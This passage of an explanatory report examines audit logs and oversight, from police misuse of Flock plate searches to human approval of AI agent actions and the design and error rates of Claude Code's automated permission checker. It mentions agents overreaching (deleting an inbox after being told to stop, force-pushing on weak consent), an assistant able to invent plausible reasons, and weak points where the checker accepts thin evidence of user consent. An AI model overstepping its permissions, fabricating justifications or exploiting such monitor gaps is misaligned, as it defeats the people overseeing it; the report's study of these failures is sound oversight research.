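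### From typed reasons to a menu

Flock has changed the reason field several times. In July 2025 it introduced a filter across California that blocks any search whose stated reason contains a banned term about immigration or reproductive healthcare. A blocked search returns no data, according to a letter from Flock to Californian agencies (Flock Safety, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) reports that officers soon got around this kind of filter by typing "investigation" or "hehehe" as the reason.

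Flock then replaced free text with a compulsory menu of offence types, taken from the categories used in US police crime statistics. Writing in *Policy Pulse* on the company's website, Thomas (2025) explained that officers would have to declare the specific offence before searching, which would leave a stronger audit trail. The ACLU objected that the menu simply gives officers a list of acceptable purposes, from which they can choose one whether or not it is true.

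Both are partly right. Free text sometimes exposed a practice because the officer didn't realise anyone would object to it, as in Buford. An officer choosing from a menu is much less likely to reveal something by accident. But a supervisor can check a menu choice like "stolen vehicle" against the case file, whereas a free-text entry like "inv" is almost impossible to disprove. The menu therefore makes a log less informative on its own but more useful when someone checks it against other records.

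404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’* describes a bulletin from a police intelligence centre in the Houston area that advised officers to reveal as little as possible, warning that public records requests could expose sensitive information. The concern may be sincere, but an officer who follows the advice leaves the same kind of log entry as one who is hiding something.

Since July 2025, departments have also been able to require a case number for every search. Flock now plans to make case numbers compulsory except in emergencies, when the system will flag the search for review. The Record's *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse* notes that the announcement did not make clear what would stop an officer from lying about the reason. An officer could copy a number from a real case. The requirement would be much stronger if software confirmed that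 the case exists, that the officer is working on it and that the plate is connected to it.

### Who may see the names and plates?

In December 2025 Flock reduced what departments can see about other agencies' searches of their cameras. Colwell (2025), a Flock executive, told customers by email that network audits would no longer include the officer's name, the plate, the vehicle's description or the typed reason. The audits would still include the agency's name, the date, the offence type and an identifying number for the search. Colwell said the purpose was "to protect active investigations and ensure officer safety".

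The change took effect on 11 December, according to a police reply quoted in *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (van Pelt, 2025). Van Pelt runs HaveIBeenFlocked, a website that criticises Flock and lets people check whether police have searched for their plate. He also quotes Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, who had said in June 2025 that every search and its reason would be permanently preserved in the audit trail of each agency whose cameras the search covered.

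Flock did have a problem to solve. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that several departments had released logs without removing the license plates. According to Van Pelt's website, it held more than 2.3 million plates from such releases. Suspects could use the site to find out that police are investigating them, and a list of plates that police have searched for also intrudes on the owners' privacy.

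But the woman in Stow discovered the alleged stalking through that website. In Berkeley, Illinois, a person who found their plate there prompted an investigation, and the officer resigned before it ended.

Departments had also used the fuller logs. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), in California, describes a July 2025 audit in which the city's police found that outside agencies had searched its data with the terms "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of the federal immigration and border agencies. EFF cites an analysis of network logs that found more than 4,000 lookups made for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus. Auditors can no longer search for those words because the logs no longer include the typed reason. HaveIBeenFlocked's *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same* explains that a department with a question about a search is now supposed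 to give the identifying number to the agency that ran it. The department, which is the forum in Bovens's terms, therefore has to get its evidence from the agency it is questioning, which is the actor.

Flock could use role-based access to protect investigations without removing this information from everyone, and the same approach would suit the clinic's log. An independent auditor could see the full log under a duty of confidentiality. A driver, like the affected people Shi and DiFranzo discuss, needs only the searches for their own plate, the authority behind each one and a way to complain. Police could delay notifying the driver while an investigation is active.

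### How much would one department have to read?

EFF reports that agencies commonly search a single city's system hundreds of thousands of times a month. If a small department receives a network log with 200,000 entries a month, a full-time reviewer working 160 hours would have about three seconds for each entry.

| Approach | Entries | Time for each | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 200,000 | 10 seconds | 556 |
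| Read a random 1% | 2,000 | 2 minutes | 67 |
| Follow up 0.07% that look suspicious | 140 | 30 minutes | 70 |

Reading every entry would take about three and a half full-time staff at ten seconds each, which is long enough to read "inv" but not to check whether it is true. The 0.07% in the last row comes from Atlanta, where the police department spent a month auditing its own searches. *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers* (Abusaid, 2026) reports that the department examined 115,578 searches and flagged about 79 for further investigation, without concluding that any of them broke the rules. A small department might find more or fewer, but investigating even 140 searches would take nearly half of one person's time, and each would probably mean contacting another police force.

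Much of this work would also be duplicated. One Houston search in van Pelt's sample covered 5,888 networks. If a reviewer in each network took ten seconds to check it, the reviews would take more than 16 hours in total, and any reviewer could reasonably assume that somebody else had checked it. HaveIBeenFlocked counted 492,000 searches by Houston police in one month.

A department's own log is often far shorter. Buford's school police ran roughly 50 searches a month, which a supervisor could read in under half an hour at 30 seconds each. It would probably be most practical for each department to review its own searches and for an outside body to check a sample from every department, with the names and plates included. That way the same search isn't reviewed thousands of times, and no chief has the final say on their own department's searches.

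### What automated review catches

In April 2026, Flock launched Audit Assistance, a tool that looks for unusual behaviour, such as repeated searches for one plate or a burst of searches in the middle of the night. Flock's announcement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance* (2026), described earlier auditing as "manual, tedious, and reactive". Kantra (2026) adds that the tool can flag an officer who searches for the same plate under several case numbers, which would catch some officers who enter case numbers to disguise misuse.

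*Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) reports that Savannah fired six police employees after the software identified possible misuse, and the mayor said that "the safeguards worked". DeKalb County suspended eight employees after an audit. In Polk County, investigators arrested a former officer in August 2026 over alleged searches from 2024 and 2025, so the evidence had been available for many months before anyone acted on it.

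Langley argues that these cases show Flock's records exposing officers who abused their power. The ACLU replies that nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so the tool might be catching 95% of them or 5%. Atlanta's low rate could likewise reflect careful officers or an audit that missed a lot.

Flock won't disclose the tool's criteria, arguing that the details would help people avoid detection. That concern is reasonable, but an independent evaluator could still test the tool confidentially by planting a few hundred improper searches among ordinary ones and counting how many it flags. The ACLU has called for an independent evaluation. Max Isaacs of the Policing Project at New York University told the Inquirer that the tool should not replace human audits until there is evidence that it works.

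Nagarajan and colleagues measured how often automated reviewers caught rule violations by AI agents, with the reviewers set to raise false alarms on at most 10% of compliant runs. On rules that combined several facts, a small model caught 60% of violations when it read a short account of each run, but only 6% when it read the full records. A larger model reading the full records caught 45%.

The short accounts also saved money when there were several rules to check. Checking one run against eight rules separately took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens (the small pieces of text in which AI companies measure usage) with the short account, compared with 240,000 when rereading the full record each time. For a single rule, writing the account first cost slightly more than it saved. The researchers also advise keeping the full records, because later checks will miss any fact the account leaves out.

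A 10% false-alarm rate would still be hard to manage. Suppose the clinic's assistant completes 10,000 tasks a month and breaks a rule in 20 of them. At the rates in this test, the reviewer would catch 12 violations and could raise 998 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 84 would be real. The clinic could reduce false alarms with a stricter threshold, but it would miss more violations. Nagarajan and colleagues also didn't test agents that try to hide evidence from the reviewer.

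Flock's tool was optional, and only about a third of its customers were using it by August 2026, when the company announced that it would make the tool compulsory. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, last updated on 11 November, gives the end of 2026 as the deadline for both the tool and the case numbers. Langley also says Flock will automatically suspend an officer's access when a search pattern looks abnormal, until an administrator has reviewed it. The page doesn't mention restoring names and plates to the network audits. In early December, DeFlock The USA's *When the Watchers Get Watched* (2026) reported that two officers in southern Illinois faced charges over alleged misuse.

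### Does logging deter people?

Officers could have known all along that Flock recorded their searches, but the Institute for Justice lists an officer in Lufkin, Texas, who allegedly searched more than 10,000 times for a former girlfriend and people she knew. A log that nobody seemed to read evidently did not deter officers like this one. We don't know how many others it deterred, because a search that never happened leaves no entry. The recent rise in cases doesn't settle the question, because it may reflect closer checking rather than more misuse.

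Deterrence depends on how likely people think they are to be caught, and random checks can raise that likelihood cheaply. If a reviewer examines a random share *s* of searches, the chance of picking at least one of an officer's *n* improper searches is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

If reviewers check a random 1% of entries, the chance of picking at least one improper search is about 5% for someone who makes five and more than 99% for someone who makes 500. The reviewer also has to recognise that the search was improper. An officer has nothing to fear from a reviewer who accepts "inv" as a reason, so the reviewer has to ask for the case behind the search and confirm that it exists. Entering an acceptable reason then offers little protection, because the officer can't predict which searches will need proof.

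People can still adapt to avoid detection. In Hall County, Georgia, a deputy resigned after running ten unauthorised searches on behalf of a co-worker who had no access to the system. The log would not show the co-worker as the person searching, and ten searches may not look unusual. Any fixed rule about suspicious patterns leaves room for this, which is a good reason to combine automated flags with random checks.

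Penalties have also varied widely. A lieutenant in Fort Bend County, Texas, received a two-day suspension for monitoring several people's locations dozens of times, while officers elsewhere have lost their jobs and faced criminal charges over a few searches. An officer who expects a short suspension may well decide the risk is worth taking.

Some misuse is easier to prevent than to deter. Croft reports that a former sheriff's office employee in Georgia allegedly searched the office's system more than 60 times after leaving. Cancelling the login would have prevented those searches. Flock is cutting its default storage period from 30 days to seven, which limits how much of a person's past movements a stalker can see, even if nobody reads the log. The ACLU, which recommends 48 hours, called this a possible step in the right direction. Existing customers will keep their current periods unless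 they choose to change them.

Stated reasons are even less reliable when the clinic uses an AI assistant. If the clinic asks the assistant to explain each look-up, it can write a plausible explanation every time, whether or not there was a good reason. The software should instead fill in the reason field from the appointment or referral that started the task. The threat of discipline also does not deter the assistant, so the privacy officer has to question the person who gave it the task.

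## Do people catch harmful actions when asked to approve them?

The clinic's log records that Dr Osei approved the referral for patient 4182, but not how closely the doctor read it. If Dr Osei overlooked the missing allergy, the clinic kept its promise that a clinician would decide about every letter, but the review made the patient no safer. In 2026 several teams measured how well people oversee AI agents, and most of the results showed poor oversight.

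### What a reviewer needs

Dr Osei approved the letter before it went out. A doctor could also supervise the assistant while it works and stop it if it opens the wrong record, or review a batch of letters the following week. Approval can prevent harm, but it takes someone's attention every time. Supervision is less work, but a fast agent can do harm before the supervisor stops it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. A later review can be as thorough as the clinic likes, but it can't recall a letter that has already been sent.

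All of these require information, time, competence and the power to refuse. Dr Osei can't spot the missing allergy from the draft alone, because a well-written letter looks complete without it, so the screen must also show the patient's record. Dr Osei then needs a minute or two to compare them, enough medical knowledge to see which omissions matter, and a manager who won't complain when a letter goes back.

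Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, found similar requirements in policies that call for "meaningful" oversight. These policies require reviewers to have the competence and authority to overrule the algorithm, to understand how it works, and to weigh all the relevant information. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that reviewers must want to do the job well and that their employer must reward them for it.

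### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment that tested whether people would approve a dangerous command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

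The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's permission checker, a separate AI model that approves or blocks actions in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The checker blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused 6 that the checker allowed. The other figures in this table are calculated from these.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
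|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the checker and a human tester would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is less than one percentage point more than the checker alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the checker caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the two checks tended to miss the same commands.

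Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, the decline in attention when people must approve many requests, most of them harmless. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same person over time. Those who reached 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start.

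The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something, which probably made them less careful. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes the same weakness in much of the research on overseeing AI, which relies on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures.

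Anthropic also had an interest in the result. The article explains why the company was making the checker the default for many Claude Code users, and mentions that business customers who use it produce about 25% more code changes. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* acknowledges that analyses published by AI labs often answer the labs' own questions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) lists independent replication and fair comparison among the typical blind spots of tests that companies run on their own products, and both apply here. Anthropic designed the checker to stop destructive and irreversible actions, so it should perform best on clearly dangerous commands. A checker that refused everything would also have scored 100%, and the article gives no false-block rate for either side of the experiment.

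These are good reasons to doubt the exact size of the gap, but weaker reasons to doubt that the testers did badly. Even if people working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss about 59%. Anthropic nevertheless advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice makes sense only if such reviews are rare enough for people to give each one their full attention.

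### What a 97% approval rate can tell us

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to the same article. Anthropic thinks this suggests that many users approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate can't show which explanation is right. If 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous, a user who reads every request and one who refuses 3% at random could both have a 97% approval rate, but the second would approve nearly all the dangerous requests.

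| | Careful user | Careless user |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 9 of 10 | 0.3 of 10, on average |
| Harmless requests refused | 21 of 990 | 29.7 of 990, on average |
| All requests approved | 97% | 97% |

In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* the share of those that the user catches, and *f* the false-block rate, then

approval rate = 1 − [*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

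If 1% of requests are dangerous, catching all of them instead of none lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point. So a manager who sees that Dr Osei approves 97% of letters learns almost nothing about how well Dr Osei reads them. The manager would need to know how many of the letters had something wrong with them, which is why the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment are much better evidence than the approval rate.

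Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task. This suggests that people do engage when they face one substantial decision in ordinary language. But users may reject a harmless plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch harmful actions.

Approving a plan also doesn't ensure that the agent will carry it out correctly. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. The clinic's assistant could follow an approved plan to refer a patient and still attach the wrong patient's scan.

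### When people write their own rules

Letting people decide in advance can reduce the number of requests. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, an airport trip and other errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had authorised, and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

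One group approved or refused every action. A second group was asked about only 10 actions, including all 7 cases of overreach, because an AI model had already allowed the other 8. The third group first set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of these categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Actions outside those categories ran automatically.

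| | Approve everything | AI model screens first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the software asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who were asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the AI model, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

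The main reason was that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Both actions that involved private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without obstructing the day's tasks. Ten of the 35 participants chose "never" for private information, and 23 chose "ask". Almost half the group approved at least one action of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

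It's unclear why this group approved more of what it saw. Perhaps people who have written rules assume the rules have already dealt with the dangerous cases. Yan's design can't test that, because people in this group saw only the actions their own rules sent back to them. Yan also added participants to the group after the initial random assignment, although the result was similar without those additions.

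"Overreach" also covers some harmless choices. Someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may want it, and their approval authorises the purchase. The study is therefore better evidence about whether people stick to limits they set in advance than about whether they recognise danger. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so users' sense of control is a poor guide to how much the controls protect them.

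People who were asked to approve every action still blocked 60% of overreach, far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. The experiments are too different to compare directly, but Yan's participants had the advantage of reading plain descriptions of what each action would do, seeing only 18 requests, and having no coding to get back to. The results were less encouraging when an AI model decided which actions needed a person's approval. The model sent every overreach action to a person, but people approved almost half of them.

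### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users tend to oversee agents differently. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, newer Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, this had risen to more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

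Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. New users rarely need to interrupt because they can refuse each step, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, so turning off approvals doesn't necessarily mean giving up oversight. But the figures don't show how many harmful actions either group caught. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early.

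Interrupting an agent works best when people can undo what it has already done. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions by agents on its public API were irreversible, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code. The clinic still needs approval for letters, because nobody can take one back once it is sent.

### Errors that look fine

People also need some sign that something is wrong before they interrupt. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran only general checks or misread available evidence of the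 defect. The missing allergy is also a silent defect, since nothing in the letter looks wrong.

In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, Dissanayake and colleagues heard how people can stay busy without evaluating anything. One described long exchanges of mostly "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever hadn't worked, which would appear in a log as plenty of human involvement.

Doctors miss plausible errors as well. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors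 into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. About 70% of participants chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Experienced reviewers catch more errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

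These experiments show how people respond to bad advice, but not how often they get it at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real consultations in which some doctors had help from an AI chatbot. The researchers could not tell those doctors' notes from the notes of doctors without it, which suggests that the doctors who had the chatbot weren't simply copying its assessments. But the comparison doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious error.

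Reviewers may also get worse over time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an automated system erodes the skills the job requires, an idea that goes back to psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". If the clinic's doctors stop writing referrals, they may lose their sense of what a good one contains. Much of the evidence about AI agents so far is self-reported. For example, one programmer interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues felt that their coding skills were getting rusty.

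### When oversight excuses a bad system

Green thinks that human oversight can do harm beyond failing to catch errors. Green's survey, published before AI agents were common, covered 41 policies on algorithms that help officials decide matters such as bail, welfare and child protection. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and 7 required meaningful human input. Green found little evidence that people could do what any of these policies required. London police, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often overruled risk scores, but typically to detain people whom the algorithm had recommended releasing.

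According to Green, the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty system. An agency can praise the algorithm for outperforming its staff and, when critics point out errors, answer that the staff make the final decision. Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before starting.

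Part of this argument applies less well to the clinic. Green's reviewers had to judge predictions, and an agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff do. Dr Osei only has to check whether the allergy is in the letter, which is easier, and may know things about the patient that the assistant doesn't. Even among Green's examples, one evaluation found that child-welfare staff overruled many of an algorithm's errors. But Green's demand for evidence still applies in full, so a clinic that promises a doctor's approval should find out whether that approval catches mistakes.

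When an automated system causes harm, the doctor using it may be blamed even if they had little control over what happened. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the person nearest to an automated system with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by shifting blame to its operator.

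One of Elish's cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they responded wrongly amid confusing alarms. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' errors. One of these reports mentioned further down that Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief suggested that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software drove.

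Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that these accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The Air France and Uber cases, however, made headlines before anyone had examined the whole system.

An audit log can make this problem worse. The clinic's log records that Dr Osei gave approval at 10:58:31, but not which manager decided how many letters a doctor should approve in an hour, or which designer left the allergy list off the approval screen. To judge Dr Osei fairly, an investigator would need to know what the screen showed, how long the letter was open, and how many other letters were waiting.

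### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. Suppose a doctor has 30 minutes a day for approvals. If the assistant asks before opening each record and saving each draft, it might make 90 requests, which leaves 20 seconds for each. If it asks only before sending a letter, it might make 15, which leaves two minutes for each. Mitchell and colleagues recommend grouping actions in this way, so that the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all of it for review. The higher rejection rate for plans is consistent with this idea but doesn't prove that people catch more harm this way, and the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were in finished work, which is what people would be reviewing here. Groups also shouldn't be too large, because a doctor who can approve 15 letters with one click may read only the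 first few.

A better approval screen would show the consequences of an action. Yan suggests that when users write a rule, the software could show examples of what the rule would cover and estimate how often the software would ask for approval. If someone keeps approving messages to the same recipient, the software could propose a rule for that recipient alone. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown in which the user can cancel, and a way to undo the action afterwards.

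For the clinic's letters, the screen could list the recipient, the attachments and any allergy in the patient's record that the letter doesn't mention. This information should come from the records system, because the assistant's own explanation could repeat its mistake. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that explanations of an AI system's output don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

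There is some experimental evidence that warnings help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In ordinary use, errors are much rarer and doctors could get used to seeing green lights, so the improvement might be smaller.

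None of these remedies measures how well the clinic's own doctors catch errors. To measure that, the clinic can plant test cases, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. Twice a week, it could add a letter about a fictional patient to each doctor's queue, give the letter a wrong recipient or leave out an allergy, and block the sending program from releasing it. After six months, each doctor would have reviewed about 50 of these letters. If a doctor caught 40 of them, the clinic could estimate that doctor's catch rate at 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%.

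Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the test results to judge performance. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted letters and concentrate on finding those. The clinic could reduce these risks by varying the errors, telling doctors that the tests exist, and responding to missed errors with breaks or a lighter workload. If the doctors caught only 10 of the 50, the clinic would need to change the approval process. Until then, it shouldn't tell patients that a doctor's approval protects them from mistakes in their letters.

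## Can an automated checker replace human approval?

In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, the permission checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than people did. The same checker does much worse on other kinds of harmful action, largely because of the information it has when it decides. This result alone therefore does not justify leaving most approvals to software.

### How Claude Code's checker decides

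The checker is part of a setting called auto mode. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, reported its launch on 24 March 2026. By November, Anthropic had made it the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, except in organisations that have configured Claude Code for US health privacy law. Their sessions start with manual approval unless someone chooses otherwise.

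Many actions never reach the checker. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads and searches skip it because they change nothing. Edits inside the project folder also skip it, because programmers can review and undo them with version control, which keeps earlier copies. The checker reviews most other actions, including operating-system commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

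The user's deny, ask and allow rules apply first, so a narrow "allow" rule still lets a matching command run unchecked. Auto mode suspends "allow" rules broad enough to let any program run. No mode automatically approves deleting a computer's critical folders, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

When an action does reach the checker, it reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not read the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get a bad action approved. It also does not read what the tools returned, because planted instructions usually arrive that way. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text. But because the checker does not see the results, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the checker cannot determine whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up.

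When Anthropic also showed it the explanations and tool results, the checker became worse at catching overreach. With only the tool calls, the checker missed the least overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The current version also reads the project's instruction file and, before some risky commands, a little information about the state of the code.

The checker works in two stages. First, a fast filter, instructed to block if in doubt, gives a one-word answer. If it flags an action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.

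More than twenty rules describe what to block, in four groups:

- destroying data or sending it outside the organisation
- weakening security, for example by turning off logging
- trusting things the agent has no reason to trust, such as code from an unknown source
- skipping reviews or changing things that belong to other people

Anthropic's documentation divides these rules into hard and soft blocks. A hard block applies even if the user asks for the action. A soft block does not apply if the action falls under a listed exception or a message specifically describes it. For example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise the agent to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but "force-push this branch" does.

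When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the run. If the checker fails to return a decision, Claude Code refuses the action, following the principle of fail-safe defaults.

### Error rates in ordinary work

In March, Anthropic tested the checker on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees and on 52 real cases of overreach. The checker blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the overreach cases. The table applies these rates to 10,000 actions, 10 of which are dangerous.

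| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False-block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Harmless actions blocked, of 9,990 | 849 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions blocked, of 10 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Dangerous actions missed, of 10 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Share of all blocks that were justified | 1% | 17% |

The second stage avoids about 809 false blocks but lets through one additional dangerous action. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the action. A programmer who can restore deleted code would probably accept it, but a clinic would not if the action sent patients' records to strangers.

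The 17% miss rate on dangerous actions is quite uncertain. It corresponds to about 9 of the 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. That interval accounts only for random sampling error. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases when adjusting the fast filter, so the checker may do worse on new ones.

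In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker correctly recognized that an action was dangerous but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the checker treated this as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

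Anthropic itself said in March that the checker was a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all permission requests, but "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

### Harm in real sessions

In August, Anthropic published a comparison of manual approval and auto mode based on real use in May and June. It covered sessions that Anthropic's safety software had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a company's live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto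 mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other level of severity.

This is better evidence than a laboratory test in one respect, because the users were doing their own work and had something to lose. But the percentages describe only flagged sessions. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety software flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automatic ones.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
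|---|---|---|
| All sessions (invented) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions (invented) | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Number of such sessions | 63 | 72 |

In this example, auto mode has the lower percentage but causes harm more often. In practice, auto mode's advantage could equally be larger than the percentages suggest. Anthropic's article does not give the totals needed to tell.

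Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. If they followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves, manual sessions will include more work where a mistake is serious. A fairer comparison would randomly assign similar tasks to the two modes. Without that, the result is a reason to doubt that manual approval is safer in practice, but it does not show that switching to the checker cuts serious harm by more than half.

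### When a request leaves out its limits

Suppose Dr Osei tells the clinic's AI assistant to "clear out the old drafts in the referral queue". The assistant deletes fourteen drafts, three of which belong to another doctor who still needs them. The command to delete those three looks the same as the command to delete the other eleven. An automated checker can distinguish them only with information about whose drafts Dr Osei meant and who owns each one.

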